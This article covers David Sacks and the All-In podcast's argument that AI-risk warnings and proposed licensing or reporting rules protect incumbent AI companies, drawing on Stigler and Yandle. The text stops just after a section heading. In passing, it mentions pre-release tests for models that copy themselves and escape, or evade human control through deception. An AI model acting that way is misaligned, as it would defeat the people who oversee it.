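# David Sacks, the All-In podcast and the argument that AI doom warnings protect incumbents

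## The podcast, its hosts and the AI debate of 2023

David Sacks is a technology investor who served as the White House's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, or "czar", from January 2025 to March 2026. He is also one of the four hosts of *All-In*, a podcast on business, technology and politics. From 2023, he and his co-hosts argued that warnings of an AI catastrophe, and the rules proposed in response, would shield the leading AI companies from competition. They also argued that a network of wealthy donors was behind the warnings. Many of those donors have ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar or hour, and some fund work on AI risk. Critics of the warnings often use "AI doomers" as a mostly dismissive label for anyone who thinks advanced AI could cause a catastrophe or human extinction. In office, Sacks pressed for federal preemption,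 in which federal law displaces state AI laws.

The dispute involves three separate questions: what advocates of regulation intend, how their rules would affect competition, and whether the risks are real. Answering one does not settle the others, though people on both sides often argue as if it did.

### The hosts and their audience

All four hosts made their names in technology as founders, executives or investors. Sacks was born in Cape Town and has degrees from Stanford and the University of Chicago's law school. He was chief operating officer of PayPal and the founding chief executive of Yammer, a workplace social network. He later ran the software company Zenefits and co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures in late 2017. The firm has backed Airbnb, Reddit and the defence start-up Anduril, according to Goldman (2025), in *Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate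 Trump's AI Action Plan*.

Chamath Palihapitiya, a Canadian born in Sri Lanka, was a senior executive at Facebook before he launched the investment firm Social Capital in 2011. He became well known for promoting special-purpose acquisition companies, shells that list on a stock exchange to merge with a private business. Jason Calacanis, from Brooklyn, co-founded the blog publisher Weblogs, Inc., sold it to AOL, and now invests his own money in very young companies. David Friedberg founded The Climate Corporation, an agricultural technology company, which Monsanto bought for $1.1 billion in 2013. He now runs The Production Board, a holding company for food, agriculture and life-science businesses. The hosts had a stake in the argument because people who invest in start-ups stand to lose when a rule keeps newcomers out of a market.

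*All-In* began in March 2020, early in the pandemic. The hosts, who call one another "besties", discuss the week's news, sometimes with a guest. The episode of 19 May 2023 had a fairly typical mix of topics. According to its show notes (All-In, 2023), the hosts spent about 37 minutes on AI, discussing first a Senate hearing that week and then "regulatory capture". They then covered Twitter's new chief executive, a government attempt to block a pharmaceutical merger, Apple's forthcoming headset, property prices, and crime in San Francisco and New York.

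The podcast had more than a million YouTube subscribers by early 2026, but that is at best a rough guide to how many people heard its arguments in 2023, because the figure is from years later and excludes people who only listen. The annual All-In Summit better shows who was paying attention. Roughly 700 people came to the first, in Miami Beach in May 2022. In September 2024 some 1,950 people paid $7,500 each to attend the third, in Los Angeles, where the speakers included Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and JD Vance, then the Republican candidate for vice-president. In July 2025 the Trump administration celebrated its AI Action Plan at a live recording in Washington that the podcast hosted with a group of legislators and investors. Goldman reported that Sacks shared the stage with his three co-hosts while serving as czar.

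### Stigler: why an industry might want to be regulated

Regulatory capture happens when a regulated industry comes to shape regulation for its own benefit. The standard reference is *The theory of economic regulation*, a 1971 paper by the University of Chicago economist George Stigler. He argued that an industry "as a rule" acquires its regulation, and that this regulation works primarily for the industry's benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the paper.

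Stigler started from the state's power to coerce. A government can tax the public and forbid firms to trade, which a company cannot do, so an industry with political influence has reason to use that power. It might ask for a subsidy, for control over the entry of new rivals, for help against substitutes (butter producers would like the state to suppress margarine), or for fixed prices. Because a cash subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it, an established industry will usually prefer a barrier to entry. Stigler proposed as a general hypothesis that every industry with enough political power to use the state will seek one.

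Several of his examples came from licensing, which requires government permission to do business. The Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. Truckers were filing more than 5,000 applications a year for new interstate certificates, yet the number of licensed carriers had fallen over the decades while the freight they hauled had grown greatly.

Stigler also tested his theory statistically, using state limits on truck weights. By the early 1930s every American state had such limits, and the railways, which were losing short-haul freight to trucks, wanted them tight. He found looser limits in states where farms owned many trucks, rail hauls were long (so trucks competed less with trains) and roads were good. Together these factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter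 for six-wheel trucks. The results fit his theory reasonably well, though a legislator who cared only about the public would also have considered the condition of the roads.

Stigler's own theory is subtler than the popular version, in which regulation always helps the biggest firm. He observed that small firms carry more weight in politics than in the market. When the government handed out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries got quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input, while the largest got only 3.8 per cent. Entry controls most reliably hurt firms that have not yet entered the market.

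Economists have since narrowed the claim. A critic writing in ProMarket listed overclaiming first among the paper's five core weaknesses, citing the words "as a rule" as the main example. Sam Peltzman, who had extended Stigler's theory in the 1970s, later offered a less absolute version. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he pointed out that a rule can do some good for health or safety and still hurt competition. Drug companies must prove to the Food and Drug Administration that new medicines are safe and effective. Large firms bear that cost far more easily than small ones, but hardly anyone concludes from this that unsafe drugs aren't a real danger.

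### Yandle: bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle's version of the idea fits the AI dispute more closely because it allows for sincere advocates. In 1976 Yandle, an economist, went to work for the federal Council on Wage and Price Stability, where he reviewed proposed regulations. He expected businesses to oppose costly rules, but he found that some were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of the rules.

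Yandle's explanation, published in 1983 in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, took its name from laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for such laws because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support the same laws because their legal competitors close for the day. The two groups need not plot together or even like each other. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, published in 1999, Yandle restated the theory in general terms, writing that social regulation lasts when both kinds of supporter demand it. The moralists give politicians a public reason to act, and the people who expect to profit supply money and influence. He thought that neither group could usually succeed alone.

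Yandle also thought that the Baptists care about the principle of a law, while the bootleggers care about its details. A ban on *drinking* on Sundays would suit many Baptists but ruin the bootleggers' trade, so the bootleggers want a ban on legal *sales*. His best modern example was the Clean Air Act of 1977, which required costly scrubbers at every new coal-fired power plant, whether or not the plant burned dirty coal. Most environmental groups welcomed it. So did producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern United States, because the rule removed much of the advantage of cleaner western coal. Yandle suggested some signs to look for: rules that prescribe a particular technology instead of a result, stricter requirements for new plants than for old ones, and "grandfather" clauses that exempt existing businesses.

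On this account, a rule can shield established firms from new competitors even if its advocates are entirely sincere. This effect is called incumbent protection, whether or not anyone intended it. Proof that AI researchers honestly fear a catastrophe would therefore not show that their preferred rules are harmless to competition, nor would proof that a rule would help OpenAI show that the researchers are insincere. Neither finding would establish how dangerous AI is.

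### Altman's testimony, May 2023

The hosts developed their argument around Sam Altman's testimony to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023. Altman was chief executive of OpenAI, which had released ChatGPT six months earlier. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models.

Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what rules they would make if they were king or queen for a day. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing, Altman said he would create a new agency to license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and revoke licences when necessary. He would also set safety standards, with specific tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape into the wild. Finally, he would require audits by independent experts.

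When other senators pressed him, he said the licence was meant mainly for models much more powerful than those of 2023. The easiest way to draw the line would be a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which a rule applies to a model. He would have preferred to draw it by capability, such as whether a model can manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. He wanted start-ups, researchers and open-source developers below the line to be left largely free. He told Senator Peter Welch that the regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other companies in the lead.

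At the same hearing, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who also favoured an agency, warned that creating one risked regulatory capture. He said rules might look strict but achieve little, except that "we just keep out the little players". Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said that "rules can enable the big guys to get bigger". The established companies disagreed about whether to create an agency. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new one and wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself.

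Altman's proposal was, on its face, a textbook case of what Stigler described: the head of a leading firm asking the state to license entry to its market. The exemption for small developers would have protected companies that build on modest models, but a newcomer that wanted to overtake OpenAI would at some point have had to cross the threshold and apply for a licence. On the other hand, the scheme would have bound OpenAI first, and Altman had raised the danger to small firms himself before Marcus named it. The transcript does not establish what he wanted, and his later conduct does little to clarify it. By May 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported, he was asking senators for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", which is hard to reconcile with a settled belief in licensing and about as hard to reconcile with a long-running plan to use it to protect OpenAI.

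### Biden's executive order, October 2023

Five months after the hearing, on 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed the first federal order to put duties on the developers of the most powerful models. Most of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) consists of instructions to government departments on matters from visas to the labelling of synthetic images. The policy database AGORA (*Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*) classes the order as applying mainly to government, not the private sector.

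Section 4.2 of the order mattered most to AI companies. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a potential "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a broadly trained, general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws on a large scale, and evading human control through deception.

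Such a company had to report its training plans, who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), how it protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous flaws. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. People usually count these in floating-point operations (FLOP), a computer's basic arithmetic steps. Owners of computing clusters with a capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report. Running at its theoretical maximum, a cluster of that size would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10²⁶ operations. California's SB 1047, the bill at the centre of the 2024 fight, later combined the same 10²⁶ figure with a cost test to define the "covered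 models" to which it applied.

Under the order, a company above the threshold had to tell the government what it was doing, but it needed no licence or other permission to continue training the model or to release it. The order required only a public consultation and a report within 270 days on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. It also directed the government to promote competition, and cited the risk that dominant firms would use their control of chips, cloud storage and data against smaller rivals.

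Someone worried about regulatory capture could still find cause for concern in the order. It directed the Department of Homeland Security to recommend ways of "regulating or overseeing" models that might help people build weapons, so the reporting duty could have been a first step toward stricter rules. But the burden in 2023 was paperwork, and it fell on firms able to pay for an enormous training run. The order did not create a licensing regime or adopt the scheme that Altman had proposed. Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.

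### Timeline

- **16 May 2023:** Altman proposes a licensing agency to the Senate subcommittee.
- **19 May 2023:** *All-In* discusses the hearing and regulatory capture.
- **30 October 2023:** Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- **7 February 2024:** State senator Scott Wiener introduces SB 1047 in California.
- **6 June 2024:** Sacks hosts a fundraiser for Trump in San Francisco.
- **29 September 2024:** Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
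- **5 November 2024:** Trump wins the presidential election.
- **5 December 2024:** Trump names Sacks as his AI and crypto czar.

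## What Sacks and his co-hosts argued about AI rules and competition

Sacks and his co-hosts worked out their argument in conversation, over several episodes, and never set it down in one place. In its strongest form it runs like this:

1. A company with one of the best AI models warns that more powerful models could be dangerous.
2. The company asks the government to license such models, or to audit them before release.
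3. Complying takes lawyers, testers and months of waiting, and much of that cost is the same for a small firm as for a large one.
4. A large firm can pay. A start-up often cannot, and the developer of an open-weight model has an extra problem, because strangers can alter the model after an auditor has passed it.
5. Some rivals give up and others never start, so the leading company's advantage hardens.

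Sacks took the argument further:

6. The officials who grant permission gain political power over the technology, including what it produces. On 14 April 2023 Sacks predicted that an approval process would favour big donors and the well connected over the next Mark Zuckerberg in a dorm room. He also complained that "trust and safety", the name technology companies give to their moderation work, had been a euphemism for censorship.
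7. Developers in other countries carry on regardless. Sacks made this point on 14 April 2023 without naming a country, and on 3 November 2023 he agreed with Friedberg that it applied to India and China. By August 2026 he was arguing that such rules might cede technological leadership to China, according to Shortform's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026), a summary of one of that month's episodes.

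Anyone can check whether a company has issued a warning and asked for a licence. The rest of the argument is a prediction about effects, and whether it is right doesn't depend on whether the company believes its own warning. The hosts often also claimed that the company raised the alarm *in order to* keep rivals out. That claim about motive needs separate evidence, such as a document or an admission, which they seldom offered.

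The predictions depend heavily on who a rule covers, since a start-up has no compliance costs under a rule that exempts it. In 2023 the hosts mostly talked as if any rule would eventually apply to everyone, and Sacks later gave a reason for thinking so.

### Palihapitiya's regulator, April 2023

A month before Altman testified, Palihapitiya, one of the hosts, had already made a similar proposal on Twitter. He wrote that a new drug, a new kind of aircraft and a new security all need a government agency's approval, and that AI would need such an agency too. He thought the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was the best model. The four hosts argued about his proposal for about 35 minutes on 14 April 2023, according to the timestamps in All-In's show notes.

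Palihapitiya wanted a new specialist agency because he expected Congress to write an inflexible law that judges would have to interpret broadly. Under his plan, companies that rent out computing power would first run a new AI program in a sandbox, a test environment sealed off from the rest of the internet. The agency would watch what the program did and decide whether to approve its release. Palihapitiya had run Facebook's developer platform, which tested outside programmers' code in much the same way. Some approvals might take days and others years, as at the FDA. People could still run whatever they liked on their own machines.

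He was thinking mainly of agents such as Auto-GPT, a program that had a language model pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision. He thought somebody would eventually tell one to exploit a flaw in Windows and bring down an aeroplane.

Sacks replied that it was too early. Drug regulators have an accepted standard of proof, the double-blind trial, in which neither patient nor doctor knows who is getting the real drug, but nobody knew what the equivalent for AI would be. He also said that because getting a medicine approved and on the market costs hundreds of millions of dollars, no drug company starts with two people in a garage, as many of Silicon Valley's largest firms did.

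Palihapitiya answered that drug trials are expensive because a company has to give the compound to hundreds or thousands of people from many groups. He said watching software in a sandbox might take a few weeks. He conceded that his plan would cause small developers some friction, but said the worst outcomes were bad enough to justify it.

The two men's disagreement depended on how expensive and slow a safety test would be, and neither had any figures. If the test is cheap and quick, the prediction about fixed costs is much weaker, but a test that took years would do to AI roughly what Sacks said the FDA had done to medicines. Palihapitiya also bet that researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI could agree on a sound test if someone gave them the task. He meant this as reassurance, but it would have two of the leading companies designing a test for their competitors, which would concern anyone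 worried about regulatory capture.

Sacks's position was milder in April 2023 than it later became. He said he believed AI would become as powerful as Palihapitiya feared, though it was not yet, and he found the pace of change disconcerting. He did not rule out regulation later, but he first wanted to see how far the companies' own safety teams could get. He also expected police to get AI tools for catching people who misused AI.

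Calacanis shared Palihapitiya's alarm, especially about criminals using AI to build thousands of fake banking sites, but he wanted the industry to regulate itself, as the film business does with its ratings. Friedberg thought regulating AI was close to impossible. He argued that the law should punish hacking and fraud whatever tool the criminal used, and that anyone who tried to control the tool itself would end up having to monitor the open internet, since people can run a model on servers in any country. Summify's machine-generated summary of the episode also lists Palihapitiya as supporting a regulator and Sacks and Friedberg as opposing one.

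Palihapitiya continued to argue for regulation outside the podcast, in an opinion piece for The Information, a technology news site, titled *The Case for Big Action to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*. He called regulation "a necessary and proven boundary condition of capitalism" and argued that expert oversight has helped economies grow, even when it comes late or works badly at first. Sacks believed nearly the opposite about the FDA.

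### Altman's testimony, May 2023

In the Senate on 16 May, Altman, the head of a leading AI company, warned about the technology and asked for licences. When the hosts discussed his appearance three days later, in episode 129, Sacks said, "Sam just went straight for the end game here, which is regulatory capture." The quotation comes from All-In Podcast Summary's *Sam Altman plays chess with regulators, AI's "nuclear" potential, big pharma bundling* (2023), which also reports that Palihapitiya still supported what it calls thoughtful oversight.

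Sacks's remark is about motive, and so is the chess image in the episode's title, since a chess player thinks several moves ahead. His evidence was the proposal itself and OpenAI's lead, which are grounds for suspicion but not proof. The exemption Altman had proposed for smaller developers counted somewhat against that suspicion.

Friedberg questioned whether a licence could work at all. The episode's show notes link to a leaderboard of open models and to the announcement of MPT-7B, an open-weight model from the start-up MosaicML. According to Summify, the hosts discussed that model's performance and cost, and compared overseeing such models to auditing every upgrade of Linux, the free operating system. Friedberg expected regulation to become even harder. He said that in five or ten years "these models all move on to the edge of the network", meaning onto people's own phones and computers,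 where they would change every day and no agency could keep track of them.

All-In Predictions (2025), a site that grades the hosts' forecasts, rated this one too early to judge in November 2025. It noted that Apple was running a model of about three billion parameters on its devices but sending harder tasks to its servers. The European Union's AI Act was placing duties on the companies that supply general-purpose models, so regulators did not have to track each device.

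Friedberg's claim is hard to reconcile with Sacks's. If no agency can police open models, a licensing rule cannot keep them off the market, and OpenAI gains little from asking for one. A defender of both men could answer that the rule would still bind identifiable businesses. A start-up would have to wait for a licence, while an anonymous developer ignored the rule and criminals used his model. On that view, licensing would damage lawful competition without making anybody safer, which is a stronger objection than either man made by himself.

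Friedberg's objection is much stronger against rules for small models than against rules for large ones. Altman meant his proposed licence mainly for models far more powerful than those of 2023, and training such a model requires a data centre full of specialised chips, which is hard to hide. The objection would apply to these models too if a company later published one or if others learned to build something as capable for much less money.

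### Bill Gurley's "2,851 Miles", September 2023

In September 2023, Bill Gurley spoke at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles about the history of regulatory capture, and the hosts cited his talk for months. Gurley is a general partner at the venture capital firm Benchmark, whose investments include Uber and Zillow. Mollman (2023), in *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI*, described him getting the crowd to shout "Regulation is the friend of the incumbent!" Gurley named the talk after the distance in miles from Silicon Valley to Washington, and he took his theory from Stigler.

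Gurley's main example from his own career was Tropos Networks, a Benchmark investment that made equipment for wireless networks covering whole districts. He said hundreds of mayors were excited about free wi-fi across their downtowns, but telephone and cable companies opposed the plan. By Gurley's account, lobbyists for Verizon and Comcast pushed bills through the Pennsylvania legislature to protect the companies from challengers like Tropos in Philadelphia, and similar rules soon spread to other states.

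Gurley was telling the story as an investor in the company that lost. Even if his account is accurate, it differs from the AI case in an important way, because he described no safety argument on the incumbents' side. A legislator who recognized that Verizon and Comcast were defending their business could vote no, but one who suspects OpenAI of the same motive still has to decide whether its warning is true.

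When he turned to AI, Gurley showed the audience a newspaper headline about Altman's testimony and said, "Sam's just getting started". He accused the leading companies of disparaging open-source software in their meetings with the government "precisely because they know it's their biggest threat". If anyone can download a good model, more start-ups can build on it and challenge the companies that sell access to their own models.

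Gurley offered no evidence of those companies' motives, but Mollman's article contains some. In March 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told *The Verge* why the company no longer published its models. He said that releasing very powerful AI openly was a bad idea and that it would one day be easy to do great harm with it. He also said that for the time being safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". He was admitting that commercial rivalry counted for more than danger, but only in OpenAI's decision to keep its own models closed. A company can guard its secrets without wanting the state to hold back everyone else. Altman had been ambiguous about whether he wanted the state to do that. He told the senators that he did not want to slow down open-source projects, then added, "We still need them to comply with things."

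Other investors were making the same case. In June 2023 Marc Andreessen, a founder of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, warned of chief executives who would profit from "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors". Mollman pointed out that venture capitalists might also benefit if the start-ups they fund find it easier to challenge the leaders. Pointing to either side's self-interest does not establish what a licence would do.

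As a remedy, Gurley wanted the law to require instant disclosure of money in politics generally, not just in AI, so that "the minute a check lands, everyone knows". That would expose lobbying for a barrier to entry without affecting sincere advocates of a safety rule.

### Biden's executive order, November 2023

With Calacanis away, the other three hosts discussed Biden's order four days after he signed it, in All-In episode 152, *Real estate chaos, WeWork bankruptcy, Biden regulates AI*. Friedberg ran the discussion and called the talk of AI destroying the world "largely fear porn".

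He made a more careful objection to the order itself, saying that officials were trying to regulate "systems and methods" when they should regulate "outcomes and applications". A court can apply a law against using software to impersonate someone and commit fraud, but a rule about the size of a model has to be revised repeatedly because the technology changes every few months. The paper behind today's language models had appeared only in 2017, and he thought the order's definitions would look medieval within three years.

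The argument for punishing outcomes is good in cases of fraud, since a court can punish the offender and often compensate the victim. It is much weaker for the harms used to justify the order, such as a model that helps an amateur make a biological weapon. Prosecuting the culprit afterwards would not undo the harm, and the developer might be unable to pay for the damage. This is why people who take the larger risks seriously want tests before release. Friedberg's preference for punishing outcomes therefore rests partly on his judgement that the catastrophes are unlikely. His complaint about fixed numbers doesn't depend on that judgement, and the order partly addressed it by letting the Commerce Department replace the first definition with its own.

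Friedberg raised another problem with the plans to label AI-generated content. Photographers have used Photoshop for 30 years, Pixar makes its films entirely on computers, and singers use pitch-correction software. He asked how much of a picture software must produce before the picture counts as AI, and he called a labelling requirement an outlandish infringement of free speech.

Sacks began by saying that the government had convicted AI of a "pre-crime". The order listed terrible things that might happen and proposed to guide the technology to prevent them. He borrowed a comparison from Steven Sinofsky, a former senior executive at Microsoft, who had gone back to his books from the early years of the personal computer. Books like *The Assault on Privacy* and *The Rise of the Computer State* forecast surveillance and mass unemployment, but no president responded by trying to guide the microprocessor.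 Sinofsky thought that if one had tried, IBM would have been delighted to help write the rules, and the industry would never have reached its potential.

Nobody can test that counterfactual, but it shows how the argument works when the incumbent isn't scheming, since IBM would only have had to accept an invitation.

Sacks was less restrained about the order's origins. The press had reported that Biden grew more worried about AI after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film in which the villain is a sentient computer program. Sacks suggested that the White House was putting this story out to hide the real one, that lobbyists and powerful people from the big technology companies had come in "clamoring for regulatory capture". He said their main target was open-source software, and that a company in OpenAI's position would want to "pull up the ladder" before that software gained momentum. He did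 not name any lobbyists or identify any clause that a company had asked for.

The order's text offers little support for the claim about open source. It put no special restriction on open-weight models, and its reporting requirement began at 10²⁶ operations for both open and closed models. Meta's largest Llama 2 model, the open-weight model the hosts praised in that episode, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on about two trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Training it took roughly 8 × 10²³ operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token.

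Sacks's best argument that day was a prediction about bureaucracy, which explains why he thought exemptions for small firms would not last. The order directed many parts of the government to write standards or consider new rules, and by his count it set up a council drawn from 29 of them. He expected the rules to pile up until companies could no longer keep track. They would then "cry uncle" and beg for a single agency, and people like Altman would be ready with a proposal for one. The result would be a "federal software commission", like the FDA for drugs and the Federal Communications Commission for telecoms.

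He thought the commission would end up regulating more than AI, because every technology company was adding AI to its products and the line between AI and other software was disappearing. "Two guys in a garage" would then lose the freedom to start a company without asking anyone.

In this version of the argument, small companies suffer even if the first rule exempts them, because it leads to others. The order as written did set a threshold between AI and other software, and a firm that added a chatbot to its accounting program fell far below it. The argument is also hard to test, because Sacks was forecasting what 29 agencies would do over several years, and Trump revoked the order after fifteen months.

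One of the hosts asked whether the order was confusing on purpose, so that the industry would plead for an agency. "I don't know if it's that conscious," Sacks answered. He thought many politicians simply believed in central planning, and that perhaps some cynics among them saw a way to get campaign contributions. A few minutes earlier he had given a different explanation for the order, blaming lobbyists. His prediction about the commission doesn't depend on either explanation.

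The hosts raised the fear of political control more than once. While Friedberg was describing the order, another host interrupted to say that it required models to account for diversity, equity and inclusion. Later, one of them complained that contradictory federal rules leave every company in breach of something, so officials can go after anyone they dislike. He cited SpaceX, which the Justice Department was suing for refusing to hire some foreigners while the new order treated foreign users of American computing power as a security concern. The machine-made transcript does not identify the speaker of either remark. Neither remark describes the order's reporting duty for AI developers.

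Sacks finished with the international race. He listed America's troubles, including debt, urban crime and too many foreign wars, and said its lead in new technology was the one bright spot. He credited that lead to private investors willing to lose their money on nine bets out of ten. He also quoted Gurley's line about the distance to Washington, but misremembered it as 2,200 miles.

Palihapitiya had by now moved some way towards the others. He told them that he had met Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, and Schumer's staff when Congress began to look at AI. As he saw it, many important and famous people had since had their say, and the result was "a little bit of a kitchen sink". He did not see why a company should have to report itself to the government when its model reached a certain number of parameters. (The order's trigger was the amount of computation, though its definition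 also mentioned parameters.)

He still wanted a regulator, but he seems to have lost much of his faith in the people who would carry out the idea. He thought the FDA was probably the best model, and he still wanted a sandbox for a few kinds of product that he believed would be easy to define. But the transcript quotes him as saying of the objections he had listed in his own article, "unfortunately, I have to say every single one of those arguments is not valid". The "unfortunately" makes sense only if he said "*now* valid", and he went on to predict chaos, with companies unable to tell whether they were breaking the rules.

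### Altman answers the charge, May 2024

The hosts put the accusation to Altman himself in May 2024, in All-In's *In conversation with Sam Altman*. He had just said that in the not very distant future, the most advanced systems would be able to cause significant harm around the world. He wanted an international agency to ensure reasonable safety testing of such systems, as other bodies oversee nuclear weapons.

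One of the hosts then cited Gurley's talk and said critics called the proposal regulatory capture because OpenAI had the money to lobby and stay close to politicians, while start-ups could not afford to deal with a regulator. Altman replied that the agency could confine itself to models trained on computers costing "more than 10 billion or more than 100 billion or whatever dollars". He said he would be fine with that and did not think it would burden start-ups.

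The figures are prices for the machines. A single training run uses them for only a few months, so it would cost much less. Even so, a $10 billion threshold would have exempted practically every company in the world in 2024, and probably every model that existed then. Altman said in the same conversation that he did not fear catastrophe from a model at the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best.

His answer considerably weakens the prediction about fixed costs, because a company that can spend $10 billion on computers can afford testers and lawyers, however new it is. The worry about needing permission remains. An agency that can delay a release might do so for political reasons, or because established companies have influence over it. A six-month delay would hurt a newcomer that had borrowed billions to catch up more than a company with a profitable product already on sale. Sacks had made the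 political part of this argument in April 2023, but nobody raised it with Altman.

The rule Altman was describing would have applied to nobody in 2024. It would have spared OpenAI as well as every start-up for the time being, so a sceptic might fairly add that OpenAI gave up nothing by making the concession. But the rule also could not have protected OpenAI from competitors that year.

Altman volunteered that regulatory capture had been "super bad in other areas" and that he would be very nervous about governments overreaching. He thought they could get AI wrong by doing even a little too much, or too little. Friedberg pressed him on proposals that, as Friedberg read them, would let officials audit a company's code and the inner workings of its models before release. Altman did not defend them. He preferred an agency to detailed legislation because he thought anything Congress wrote down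 would be out of date in 12 months. He said the agency should test what a model can do, as regulators test an aeroplane's safety before certifying it, and would not need to read all the code. He said a model should be tested if, for example, it could repeatedly improve itself, or could design and deploy a biological weapon without human help.

Like Altman, Friedberg disliked inspections of code, and he thought technical definitions went out of date. But when he spoke of regulating outcomes in November, he meant that the law should step in after somebody had committed a crime, whereas Altman meant that an agency should examine a model's behaviour before anyone could use it. Such approval, like an aeroplane's certificate, is a form of permission, and Sacks had objected to requiring permission from the start.

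In the interview, one of the hosts also said that Llama 3, Meta's new open-weight model, had come close to GPT-4, and asked how OpenAI could stay ahead of open source. Altman said he hoped to stay well ahead, but that the company would have to build lasting value "the old fashioned way", with a good product at a good price. He expected the world to have many very capable models. After Altman left, Palihapitiya told the others he took this to mean that the leading models would end up roughly equal and that the profits would come from the products around them. If so, OpenAI's technical lead was not protecting it very well. That might give OpenAI a stronger reason to want a legal barrier, and it shows that the company did not yet have one. The hosts discussed the interview for about five minutes and did not return to regulation.

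### From motive to effect and back

Nearly three years after his remark about Altman's end game, Sacks himself separated the claim about motive from the claim about effect, this time in criticizing Anthropic. In the episode of 27 March 2026, he said the company wanted "a permissioning regime in Washington for chips and models", which he thought far too heavy-handed. He allowed that Anthropic might be acting out of ideology rather than a wish to shut out competitors, but said the result was capture either way, because such a regime "plays into the hands of the big companies" and leaves newcomers facing barriers they cannot overcome. The remarks appear in MRC Free Speech America's *David Sacks Calls Out Anthropic's Regulatory Plot* (2026), whose headline uses the word "plot" even though Sacks had said the motive might be ideological.

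This is the most defensible version of the argument. Sincere researchers can support it without feeling insulted, and whether it is right depends on what a particular rule does to particular companies. But it stretches the word "capture" to include rules that protect large firms by accident, which "incumbent protection" describes more plainly.

Sacks did not keep to it, and by August 2026 he was again describing regulatory capture as the strategy of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) explained his charge that Anthropic uses fear of AI to persuade the government to adopt strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet. (The DMV is the office where Americans get their driving licences.) As in his first comment on Altman, Sacks was claiming that the purpose of the fear is to damage competitors.

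The hosts as a group had also changed their position by June 2026. In an episode that month, they said that warnings about AI risk had enabled regulatory capture by large companies, and they called for the industry to regulate itself, according to Shortform's summary. Calacanis and Sacks had already favoured self-regulation in April 2023, when Palihapitiya wanted an FDA-style regulator for AI. The summary does not record whether he still wanted one.

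## The claim that wealthy donors created the alarm

In 2023 the hosts mostly blamed companies, above all OpenAI, for the alarm about AI. By 2025 Sacks was also blaming philanthropists. He argued that rich donors in the EA movement had paid for research groups, fellowships, journalism and campaigns, and that their money had turned a fringe worry into a political issue. In his account, a few donors were behind hundreds of apparently independent organizations.

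Much of the money is real, and anyone can look up the larger payments. But Sacks drew two questionable conclusions from them: that the warnings are hype, and that the whole effort helps a leading AI company shut out competitors.

### What the hosts said in 2023 and 2024

The obvious occasion for the claim was the OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman on 17 November 2023. Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023) reported that people with deep ties to EA held three of the six seats on the nonprofit board that controlled the company. Helen Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), the grant-maker that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz funds, and had moved to a Georgetown think tank that Open Philanthropy supported. Tasha McCauley sat on the board of Effective Ventures, one of EA's main institutions. Adam D'Angelo was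 a director of Moskovitz's software company, Asana. In September 2023, OpenAI had told a journalist that none of its directors were effective altruists.

Other people connected the board to the donors almost immediately. *Disaster Altruism and the Weekend Revolution at OpenAI*, a commentary on the firing, pointed readers to speculation about the EA directors, their links to Moskovitz and his "battle with Altman". Marc Andreessen reposted a message telling "doomer people" that they had wasted their one chance on a stunt. Someone replied to the original message that EAs had planned to infiltrate the company all along.

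*Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* (Lichtenberg, 2023) quoted a post in which Sacks instead called for Altman's return, a board of "founders and investors who have skin in the game", and the conversion of the nonprofit into an ordinary company. When the hosts discussed Altman's firing in episode 155 of the All-In Podcast, after he had been reinstated, Sacks thought the most likely cause was a panic over Q*, a research advance that let OpenAI's models do simple mathematics reliably. He noted that two of the directors came from nonprofits but did not mention who funded those nonprofits. Palihapitiya was more interested in the staff, who had good reason to want Altman back because they were about to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion.

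The first full statement of the donor claim dates from 2025. In 2024, Sacks had voiced some of the alarm himself. He wrote that AI was a wonderful tool but that artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as people at most tasks, was "a potential successor species". He found it unsettling that OpenAI had made building one its mission.

### The episode of 31 May 2025

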